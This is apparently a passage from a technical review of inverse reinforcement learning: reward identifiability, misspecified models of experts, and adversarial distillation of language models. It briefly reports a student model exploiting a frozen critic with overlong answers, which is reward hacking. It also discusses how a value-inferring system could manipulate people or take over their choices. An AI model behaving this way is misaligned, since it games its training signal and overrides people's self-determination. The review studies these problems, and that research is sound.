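With AIRL's reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, which the original ant had never done. This is good evidence that the reward contained more than the expert's movements. But the new policy got about 41 percent of the return from training on the true reward. GAN-GCL's failure is weaker evidence about transfer, because it also did badly on the original task.

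Restricting rewards to states can make imitation worse. On HalfCheetah with no change of environment, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on actions and 892 when it could depend only on states. The expert scored 1,811.

Training a new policy from scratch is hard even with AIRL's final reward. The classifier mostly learns to separate the expert from the current policy, so it may stop penalising mistakes that only earlier policies made. A new policy makes those mistakes again at first. To reduce the problem, Fu and colleagues also trained the classifier on steps from the previous 20 rounds. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL with "options", which are skills that last for several steps, and reports rewards and policies that generalise in complex transfer tasks.

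### What a random expert reveals

AIRL relies on experts whose choices are partly random. Entropy regularisation also changes the theorem about the reward player. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the gap between the reward player's loss and its minimum is proportional to how much worse the reward's softmax policy fits the expert, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, than the best-fitting policy in the class. If some reward in the class explains the expert exactly, the optimal rewards are those whose softmax policy is the expert's policy. The zero reward is then no longer optimal, unless the expert takes all actions equally often.

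Cao and colleagues describe the rewards that remain. Let λ be the weight of the entropy bonus, and suppose the expert takes every action with positive probability. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their theorem says that exactly one reward makes π_E optimal with v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, so the expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping but does not constrain v. Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving one unknown per state. Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π_E, which for λ = 1 is AIRL's f before the split.

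The theorem assumes that λ, which measures how much the expert values randomness, is known. Doubling both λ and v doubles the reward and leaves the policy unchanged, so the scale of the reward depends on the assumed value of λ.

### Two experts with the same reward

A second expert with the same reward can fix v if it has a different discount factor or acts in a different environment. The formula must give the same reward for both experts, so for every state and action

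λ log π₁ + v₁ − γ₁T₁v₁ = λ log π₂ + v₂ − γ₂T₂v₂

where T₁v₁ is the average of v₁ over the next state. These are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues call the two situations "value-distinguishing" if, once the log terms are removed, every solution has v₁ or v₂ constant. They prove that this fixes the common reward up to a constant.

The discount factor helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. In the two rooms, a reward of 1 per step in B and a single reward of 9 for the right-hand door are both worth 9 at γ = 0.9, so they predict the same behaviour. At γ = 0.5, the first is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 and the second is still worth 9. With λ = 1, an expert with this lower discount factor would go to B 73 percent of the time under the first reward and more than 99.9 percent under the second.

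Observing an expert with a different discount factor still doesn't show how the corridor compares with the rooms, because every expert leaves the corridor after one step. Suppose instead that the second expert has the original discount factor but the door to B is blocked, so it can only stay in the corridor or enter A. Suppose also that rewards depend only on the place. If this expert stays half the time, then r(corridor) = r(A) − ln 2. The corridor's reward must be lower than A's because an agent that stays can choose again at the next step, and the entropy bonus makes that choice worth ln 2. The first expert goes to B 90 percent of the time, which gives r(B) = r(A) + 0.244. Together, the two experts' behavior determines the rewards for the corridor, A and B as about −0.69, 0 and 0.24, up to an added constant.

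In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the value-distinguishing condition into an easy test. The test puts the coefficients of v₁ and v₂ into one matrix. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of independent equations, is 2n − 1. The rank is one short of 2n because the constant remains undetermined. The test extends to any number of experts.

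If only the discount factor differs, the test reduces to checking whether the differences between the transition tables of different actions have rank n − 1. In the two-room example, the required rank is 2, but the actual rank is 1 because the only choice is in the corridor.

In 100 random environments with 18 states and five actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. Rolland and colleagues also recovered the reward on a grid of 100 cells from two experts whose moves went in unintended directions at different rates. They recovered it there too when the experts differed only in their discount factors.

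In practice, the transition probabilities are usually estimates, and tiny errors can change the rank of a matrix. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a stricter test, which requires the estimated matrix to have the right rank by a margin that grows with the size of the errors. A small margin means the equations are nearly redundant, and Cao and colleagues warn that this can make the recovered reward unstable.

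A deadline can sometimes replace the second expert. An expert with one step left considers only the immediate reward and any known final reward, while an expert with ten steps left also has to consider where its actions lead. If the reward doesn't change over time, the way the policy changes as the deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for this, which include that the expert can reach every state and that its actions allow enough different patterns of visits.

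### Rewards that no number of experts can reveal

Some rewards never affect a decision. If a farmer can't influence the weather, an extra reward on sunny days doesn't change the farmer's choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that when there is an exogenous variable, one whose changes depend only on its own previous value, the learner can't identify the reward up to a constant, however many experts it observes. Such variables, including customer demand and stock market fluctuations, are common in economics.

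But a learner doesn't always need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues say that earlier environments cover a new one if every reward that fits the earlier experts' behavior leads to an optimal policy in the new environment. They show that this holds exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further, which can be checked by comparing two matrix ranks.

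Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with wind, where the state included the wind's direction. The reward still could not be identified, but once the learner had data from four experts who had faced different wind patterns, further experts added no information. The learner could then compute an optimal policy for any other pattern. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of possible wind directions.

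In a standard model of a firm's investment decisions, with productivity as the exogenous variable, the matrix had a rank of 552, well below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Two experts with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were still enough to predict how a firm would behave with shocks of size 0.6. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they could identify it exactly. Even the usual additive constant was determined, because those features can't express a constant reward.

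### Choosing what the expert faces

An experimenter who can design the environments needs only a few of them to learn about the reward. Amin and Singh study experts who act exactly optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state, and they assume at first that the experimenter can set any transition probabilities.

The first stage finds the best and worst states. For each pair of states, the experimenter lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state. The agent likes the state it chooses at least as much as the other. One environment can test many pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.

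The second stage measures every other state against the worst and best states. The agent can stay in the state permanently or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward is 70 percent of the way from the worst to the best. The experimenter finds each state's indifference point by repeatedly halving the range of α, working on all states at the same time.

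Any non-constant reward can be recovered up to a scale factor and an additive constant. For d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε). With 100 states and an error of 1 percent of the range, about 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to measure the rest.

Few experimenters have this much control. When only a limited set of environments is available, Amin and Singh recommend choosing each time the environment guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards. This takes more experiments than the best possible strategy, but only by a logarithmic factor. They tried it on their 10 by 10 mazes, where a single maze had left an average worst-cell error above 5. The error was 0.27 after 25 mazes chosen this way, and at best 0.97 after 25 chosen at random.

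### Known payoffs in economics

Economists often have only one environment, so they fix v with an assumption. Their models usually explain random behaviour by assuming that the agent always picks the best option, but that each option's payoff includes a random shock the observer can't see. Kang proves that for a standard distribution of shocks, this model and entropy regularisation predict the same behaviour, so no recording can show which is right. The results on identifying rewards therefore apply to both.

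The classic assumption is an anchor action, an action in each state whose reward the economist already knows. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, it is replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine is part of the model. Set the anchor's reward to zero and let λ = 1. The softmax formula for the anchor action then becomes

V(s) = γ E[V(s′) | s, anchor] − log π_E(anchor|s)

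This equation contains no unknown rewards, and it has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Substituting this solution for v in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward of every other action. Unlike AIRL, this method works with random transitions and with rewards that depend on actions.

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction". That is true for describing behaviour in the original environment, since any softmax policy can be fitted by some reward with the chosen anchors. But predictions for a changed environment can be wrong if the anchors are wrong. In the two rooms, staying is the only action, so it must be the anchor, and both rooms get a reward of zero. If the anchor in the corridor is the door to A, then V(corridor) = −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30, and the reward for the other door is ln 0.9 + 2.30 ≈ 2.20. The model thus attributes the expert's whole preference to the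 door. If the expert cares about the rooms instead, the model will wrongly predict that the expert keeps using the same door after the swap.

Such assumptions are more credible when the anchor has a price, as a bus engine does. Estimating the reward is a separate difficulty. Kang explains that the classical methods must know or estimate the transition probabilities, and that their computing or data requirements grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A 2025 method by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues keeps the anchor but replaces the classical estimation steps with gradient descent.

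### Choosing well with the rewards that remain

More experts may not be available, and a convenient assumption may be false. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of candidate rewards and choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over that set. PAGAR used a similar worst case to train policies, but Lazzati and Metelli apply the idea to any decision that depends on the reward. The evidence can include comparisons between trajectories or policies as well as demonstrations.

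They call the smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for that decision. In the two rooms, seeing the expert go to B has an uninformativeness of 0 for imitation, because a learner that copies the expert loses nothing under any reward. If the door to B is blocked and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the uninformativeness is 9, the worst-case regret of tossing a coin between A and the corridor. Learning that the expert likes A at least as much as the corridor would reduce it to 0, although most of the reward would still be unknown. A designer can therefore use the measure to judge whether more evidence is worth collecting for a particular purpose.

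If the decision is to report a single reward, the most robust choice is the one whose distance to the furthest candidate is smallest. This reward is a kind of centre of the set of candidates, and it may lie outside the set.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates only how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. It finds the largest and smallest differences in return that the evidence allows and reports the midpoint, so the worst-case error is half the distance between them. Both searches are convex problems, and the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that some reward satisfies every constraint from the evidence by a margin.

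One example is a simulated road with three lanes, where Alice likes balls, squares and triangles to different degrees. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02 across the candidate rewards. Rob-ReL estimates it at 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82, while a reward picked arbitrarily from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Since the range includes both negative and positive values, the evidence doesn't show which policy Alice prefers.

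## Experts who make mistakes

Lazzati and Metelli's bounds, like every other inference from an expert's behaviour, depend on an assumption about how the expert turns rewards into actions, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. Ng and Russell assumed that the expert always takes a best action, and the maximum entropy methods assume that it takes better actions more often, according to an exact formula. People fit neither model, since they tend to discount hyperbolically, so that a day's delay matters much more for a reward due today than for one due next year, and they are often sensitive to risk. An observer is therefore unsure of both the reward and the model, and sees only the behaviour they produce together.

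In the two rooms, this uncertainty can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose the expert goes to B. It may want B, with rewards of 1 in B and −1 in A, and plan well. Or it may want A, with those rewards reversed, but always choose the door with the lowest return. Further observation can't distinguish the two, because an agent that picks the best option under a reward and an agent that picks the worst option under the negative of that reward make the same choice even if someone swaps the doors, blocks one or adds a third room. Amin and Singh's carefully chosen gambles would recover the second agent's reward with the wrong sign.

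### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this example into a general argument. They call the behavioural model a planner, and they assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching for longer would add nothing. The argument has six steps:

1. Any reward is compatible with any policy. For every policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is, so behaviour alone rules out no reward.
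2. The observer therefore needs some other reason to prefer one planner-reward pair to another. The usual choice is Occam's razor, which favours the pair with the shortest description as a computer program.
3. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because anyone who has the pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward.
4. Three useless pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises the immediate reward. The last reverses the signs of both parts of that pair.
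5. Reversing the signs of the intended planner and reward takes only a few more instructions, so a pair with exactly the opposite reward is about as simple as the intended one.
6. The intended pair is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how serious they are.

Steps 3 to 5 require a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as finding a maximum or changing a sign are short, because someone could rig a language to give the intended pair a one-character description. Step 6 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to include such details.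 People also disagree about which choices are rational, and one person's answers may depend on the order of the questions. The policy doesn't settle these disagreements, so any particular answer adds information beyond the policy.

The problem of the reversed sign doesn't depend on step 6. We have no reason to expect the intended pair to be the shorter of the two, since a program that picks the largest value is no longer than one that picks the smallest. A difference of a few instructions could matter, but it could favor either pair. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely.

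Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the useless pairs remain simple even when the measure includes running time, provided that the planner can read the reward's program. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in step 4, but one could get around this by using one useless pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

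In physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, contrasts this with preferences, where two accounts of a person can also be "prediction-identical" but the difference between them matters to anyone who acts on them. A helper who thinks the expert wants B and one who thinks it wants A predict the same behaviour, but they would carry the expert to different rooms. With rewards between −1 and 1, choosing the wrong room can lose up to 18 in total reward, and a helper who knows nothing about the reward can do no better than toss a coin, which can lose 9 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy an agent follows, its regret under some reward is at least half of the largest regret possible.

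### Getting the sign right

People do infer one another's preferences, and they often agree in their judgements. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Even a weak assumption can rule out the perverse planner. Suppose we assume only that the expert does at least as well as someone who chooses doors at random. In the two rooms, an expert who goes to B must then like B at least as much as A, which is Ng and Russell's condition again. With three rooms, the expert can meet the assumption without choosing the best room. If the rewards are 1 in A, 0.8 in B and 0 in C, a random choice earns 0.6 on average, so an expert who goes to B still passes. The assumption doesn't rule out the useless rewards,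 because a reward for doing whatever the expert does gives the expert a perfect score.

Another reply is to look at how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, though he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money, and be using an algorithm that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and be using one that estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Her action fits both explanations, but her reasoning would distinguish them.

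This works only if the observer can tell that a quantity in Alice's head stands for her chance of winning. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help too, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many normative assumptions when we interpret such behaviour.

One can also try to learn the planner, or behavioural model, from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn this model and the reward in two separate steps, but found significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate's review.

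### Models that are slightly wrong

Researchers usually pick a standard model of the expert and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors three of these models can tolerate. The first is the optimal expert. The second is the Boltzmann-rational expert, which follows Ramachandran and Amir's formula for fallible experts, with β in place of α. The third is the entropy-regularised expert, which follows a similar formula, but its values include a bonus for the randomness of its future actions.

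That bonus can make a large difference. If room A again has two buttons that do nothing, B is better than A by 0.1 per step, and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational expert goes to B 71 percent of the time. An entropy-regularised expert goes there only 0.5 percent of the time, because the bonus for choosing between the buttons outweighs B's higher reward. An observer who mistook this expert for a Boltzmann-rational one would conclude that A is better by 0.59 per step.

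Skalse and Abate considered two standards for the inferred reward. It may have the same optimal policies as the true reward, or it may also rank all other policies in the same order. They assumed unlimited data, and obtained these results:

| Assumed model | Optimal policies are still right if | The whole ranking is still right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | no error is safe | no error is safe |
| Boltzmann-rational | the expert sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | only β is wrong |
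| Entropy-regularised | there is no simple description | only the weight of the entropy bonus is wrong |

An observer who assumes an optimal expert has to interpret every mistake as a preference. The Boltzmann model allows for some mistakes. Suppose an expert facing three doors picks B 60 percent of the time, C 30 percent and A 10 percent, and picks C more often than A only out of habit. An observer using the Boltzmann model correctly infers that B is best, but may wrongly conclude that C is better than A.

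A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point and also covers experts who are slightly mistaken about the goal. If the expert acts in every environment as if it had a reward close to the true one, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does.

Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more dangerous. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values would give a nearly correct reward, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this fails in the worst case. In one of their examples, an agent can go straight to an exit or pass through a side room. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1 and the detour 0, and the expert's discount factor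 is 0.9 but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer then can't rule out an extra reward of 182 for entering the side room and a penalty of 200 for leaving it one step later, because 0.91 × 200 = 182 and the two appear to cancel. This is potential shaping with the wrong discount factor. At the true factor, the discounted penalty is only 180, so the detour gives a total of 2 and beats the direct route.

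If the observer keeps planning with 0.91 in the same building, it still takes the direct route. The harm comes from using the inferred reward with the correct discount factor. The example also relies on large payments that nearly cancel. If the extra payment and charge were capped at 1, they would change the comparison by at most about 0.01, so the error could reverse only choices between options whose values differ by less than that. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

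The damage can be measured in general by a distance between rewards, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. For all three models, if there is any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, as long as actions make some difference to what happens. Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so errors in the discount factor are likely in practice.

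Their example of why transition probabilities matter is a grid where an agent slips. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Trying to move right earns 1 on average under both. If each leftward move earns the negative of the matching rightward move, the two rewards can't be told apart from behaviour on the slippery grid. Without slipping, moving right is better under the first reward and moving left is better under the second.

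Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. If B is better than A by 0.001, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 goes to B 50.2 percent of the time. If A is better by the same amount, the expert goes to B 49.8 percent of the time. Mistaking one case for the other lowers the reward by at most 0.009 in this building, because the expert is almost indifferent between A and B. Skalse and Abate agree that the problem is not very worrying when rewards are nearly zero, but they prove that it remains when all the rewards have a fixed overall size.

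These are worst-case results, so one problematic pair of rewards is enough to establish them. Experimental results have been somewhat more encouraging. Skalse and Abate report that Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the reward, but these shrink as the model improves.

### Experts who are still learning

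People may also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then find the best action with a simple rule, which is to predict that it is whatever the person did last. Over T choices, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's own regret.

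The observer can't learn how good the other actions are. A person who soon stops going to A may dislike it slightly or intensely, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that the average error in the reward shrinks to zero. Here too, the observer can learn more by making a stronger assumption about the person. If the person's choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β, the observer can fix the sum of the rewards and work out their sizes from the long-run frequencies of the actions.

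### What the game offers

The imitation game needs no planner, because it uses only how often the expert visits each state. The learner's task is the same whether the expert wants B and plans well or wants A and plans perversely, and in both cases a learner that goes to B does as well as the expert. If the expert wanted A, the learner's return can be 18 below the best possible, but its imitation gap is still zero.

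This protection applies only to the policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that a reward inferred under the wrong model may not be the agent's own.

Syed and Schapire objected that a learner using Abbeel and Ng's method may copy the expert's faults. The learner may also do much worse than the expert if it can't do everything the expert does. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. The reward player can put all its weight on stars, and the learner may then waste time chasing them and score few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. Christiano suggests the human look at the learned reward and demonstrate again without collecting stars.

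A learner can correct an expert's mistakes if the designer knows whether each feature should raise or lower the reward, which is how Syed and Schapire's learner drove well after watching a driver who tried to hit cars. But choosing those signs is a normative assumption. A designer who rules out rewards for collisions has decided that a driver who hits cars is making a mistake, or at least that the learner shouldn't share the driver's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore still applies to the game, though the designer only has to say what is good and doesn't need a full model of why the driver does otherwise.

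### Inferring human values from conduct

One reason to infer people's values from what they do is that imitation has limits. Rawat and Rust point out that a model that only summarises people's behaviour can't show whether a new tax or regulation would make them better off. An assistant meant to help people do better than they do alone also has to identify which of their actions are mistakes. The negative theorems don't make this impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair", and hope that with a few assumptions about the planner and the reward, the rest can be inferred from data.

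Skalse and Abate argue that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error, and that guaranteeing accurate inferences about people's preferences may be prohibitively difficult in realistic situations. They recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining behavioural data with other sources of information.

A system that acts on inferred values can also change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention manipulative advertising, where a system might persuade people to buy something and then infer that they like it. Even a system with the correct reward can have a reason to interfere. Suppose a person gets a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A, but goes to A by mistake one time in ten. A system that takes over the choice raises the person's return from 8.1 to 9. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their formalism doesn't capture self-determination, so the takeover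 would be a pure gain for a system that maximised this reward.

Imitation avoids this incentive, because a learner that only has to match the person gains nothing by correcting them. It also seems to limit the learner to human ability, but Christiano argues that the learner could go far beyond what people can do unaided if the people it imitates can use AI systems themselves. He considered it an open question whether this would make full use of AI systems' abilities.

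## Demonstrations and inferred rewards in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can treat this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the transitions are deterministic and the reward usually comes only at the end, so they treat the whole answer as a single action. Potential shaping then adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt.

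Supervised fine-tuning, a standard stage in training language models, is behavioural cloning with log loss. It raises the probability the model assigns to each token in answers that an expert wrote.

Some of the arguments for using a game are weaker for language models than for robots. The environment's dynamics are already known, and a program can restart generation from any partial text. Interaction still lets the model train on its own partial answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it only on the expert's. But *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that with deterministic transitions, the entropy-regularised game and maximum likelihood select the same reward from a given class. Any statistical advantage over fine-tuning therefore has to come from the choice of reward class. The class could provide one because it may be easier to describe what makes an answer correct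 than how a particular expert writes.

### Many correct answers, one demonstration

A mathematical problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation. The expert shows one of them, but the learner only has to produce any correct solution to each new problem. Joshi and colleagues show that likelihood training can fail to teach the learner to do this even when every demonstration is correct.

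Suppose a question has 20 possible answers and the designer knows that one of two marking schemes is right. Scheme 1, the right one, accepts answers 1 to 11. Scheme 2 accepts answer 1 and answers 12 to 20. The expert always gives answer 1. A natural way to use likelihood is to assume that the expert picks at random among the correct answers. Each demonstration then has probability 1/11 under scheme 1 and 1/10 under scheme 2, so the learner chooses scheme 2. It then picks at random from that scheme's list and is right one time in ten. More demonstrations make the learner favor scheme 2 more strongly, and after 100 of them it looks about 14,000 times as likely as scheme 1.

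The imitation game avoids this difficulty. Only answer 1 earns full marks under both schemes, so the learner gives answer 1. This is consistent with the equivalence with maximum likelihood, because the reward player in the game may also mix the schemes. Under an equal mixture, answer 1 has a reward of 1 and every other answer has ½, so a softmax policy with little randomness nearly always gives answer 1. Likelihood training would also learn to give answer 1 if it considered such mixtures instead of committing to a single scheme.

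A learner that repeated the expert's answers would also succeed here, but it would have nothing to repeat on a new question. In another of Joshi and colleagues' examples, one scheme accepts only the answer 0 to every question, and the other accepts both 0 and 1. The first scheme is the true one, so every demonstration is 0. A policy that answers 0 to the questions it has seen and 1 to all others still gives the demonstrations the highest possible likelihood. A real model would probably generalise better, but maximising likelihood alone doesn't ensure it.

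### Learning from eight marking schemes

Joshi and colleagues' own learner keeps a weight for every candidate reward. For rewards of 0 or 1 and an expert who is always correct, it works as follows:

1. Give every reward a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, add up the weights of the rewards that accept each answer, and give the answer with the largest total.
3. Look at the expert's answer, and set the weight of every reward that rejects it to zero.
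4. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.

The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, where |R| is the number of candidate rewards, even though it never finds out whether its own answers were right. In step 2, the learner chose an answer with at least as much weight behind it as the expert's. The rewards under which only the expert's answer is right therefore have no more total weight than those under which only the learner's answer is right. Step 4 adds the first of these amounts and step 3 removes at least the second, so the total weight never rises above |R|. The true reward's weight never drops to zero and doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes it is at least 2^M. Since this weight can't exceed the total, 2^M is at most |R|.

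The doubling is essential. Take eight marking schemes, of which scheme 1 is true, and seven questions with two possible answers each. On each question, the expert's answer satisfies every scheme except one false scheme, which is different each time, while the other answer satisfies every scheme except scheme 1. A learner that only discards schemes and takes a majority vote faces a tie on every question, so it may be wrong all seven times. With doubling, scheme 1 has a weight of 2 after the first mistake. On the second question, the expert's answer has a total weight of 7 and the other has 6, so the learner gets it right, and it makes no further mistakes.

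To answer new questions after training, the learner picks one of its successive policies at random. With m demonstrations from an expert who is always optimal, a slightly gentler version of the update falls short of the expert by at most

(16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ)) / m

with probability 1 − δ. For a million candidate rewards, a shortfall of at most 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 5,300 demonstrations. For a million million candidates it takes about 9,700. The number of possible answers doesn't matter.

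Joshi and colleagues learned of Syed and Schapire's algorithm while writing their paper, and found that they could adapt it into a similar method by using one feature per candidate reward. Their own learner passes over the data once instead of repeatedly. When the expert is optimal, halving the learner's error takes twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under Syed and Schapire's bound. This advantage shrinks when the expert is imperfect.

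They also show that, for an optimal expert, assuming a small class of rewards is weaker than assuming a small class of policies. Any list of candidate policies yields an equally long list of rewards, each giving 1 to the answers its policy might produce and 0 to the rest. The reverse fails because a single reward may have infinitely many optimal policies.

Joshi and colleagues call their approach "reward hedging" and distinguish it from inverse reinforcement learning, because the rewards it uses along the way need not explain the expert's behavior. Reward hedging isn't yet a practical replacement for fine-tuning, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every candidate. If the candidates are neural networks, the number of weights to store grows exponentially with the number of network parameters.

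### Training against a critic

Practical systems replace the list of rewards with one neural network, the critic, and update it as the model improves. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used this approach to train small "student" models to imitate a "teacher", OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, from its text alone. The critic D gives each answer a score, and the payoff for a prompt is

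−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The student maximises the average payoff and the critic minimises it. Equal scores give 0.69, and a lead of 3 points for the teacher gives 0.05.

The data were about 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chats, with the teacher's answers. The main baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. GPT-4o scored the results on 500 held-out prompts. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after fine-tuning and 50.8 after training against the critic. The teacher scored 51.7, and a student with 14 billion parameters reached 52.1. These gains are small, and Ye and colleagues chose the checkpoints by GPT-4o's scores. The smaller student's answers also averaged 414 tokens after training with the critic, compared with 320 after fine-tuning, and the extra length may have raised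 its score. But human raters also preferred the critic-trained students in most comparisons.

The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter student shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower. As Joshi and colleagues' theory allows, copying the expert's wording more closely did not bring the student closer to the expert's quality.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether a critic is useful as a fixed reward. They trained a critic on a frozen student's answers, froze it, and then trained the student on the critic's scores. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the critic with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. They saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps when the critic kept learning. Without its own warm-up, the critic gave little useful feedback, and the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, no better than after fine-tuning.

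*SODA* (2026) attributes "severe training instability" and prohibitive memory use to Ye and colleagues' approach, and proposes a method that needs fewer computing resources and no adversary.

### What the critic's score measures

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best possible critic gives an answer y to prompt x the score

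log [teacher's probability of y / student's probability of y] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for all answers to the prompt. In their example, the teacher gives answers of type A 80 percent of the time and type B 20 percent, and the student does the opposite. The critic then scores A above B by log 16 ≈ 2.77. Once the student matches the teacher, the gap is zero, as with GAIL's classifier. The score therefore measures what the student still has to change.

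The score also shifts after every update to the student. To steady it, Ma and colleagues fill half of each critic batch with comparisons from a pool of recent student answers. If the pool is split evenly between A and B, the initial gap falls to 2.01, but the critic would still score A 0.77 higher than B when the student already matches the teacher. The pool covers only about 16 steps, so this bias should fade as old answers leave it.

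They trained two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 192,014 answers from GPT-5 Chat, and compared them with students trained with Ye and colleagues' method. The pool raised the average score over four test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and on which of three models judged the answers. The pool did better in all 24 individual comparisons, but these shared prompts and so are not independent.

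The critic stayed informative in one run of 748 updates, picking out the teacher's answer about 90 percent of the time both with and without the pool. Its accuracy fell below chance once with the pool and six times without it. The high accuracy also means that the students' text remained easy to recognise. The two final critics ranked the same answers differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.80, so at least one of them didn't accurately capture what makes the teacher's answers good.

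### Reasoning without an answer key

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a critic to teach reasoning. The demonstrations contain only final answers, but the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Likelihood training would have to sum the probability of the expert's answer over every possible line of reasoning, which is infeasible.

Their critic is given both the expert's answer and the model's, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 and the model 0 if the pick is right, and the rewards are swapped if it is wrong. On the mathematical tasks, a tie gives the critic 0.55 and the model 0.6, so the game is not quite zero-sum. A critic that can't tell the answers apart would average only 0.5 by guessing, so it does better to declare a tie, which keeps the noise of random guesses out of the model's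 reward.

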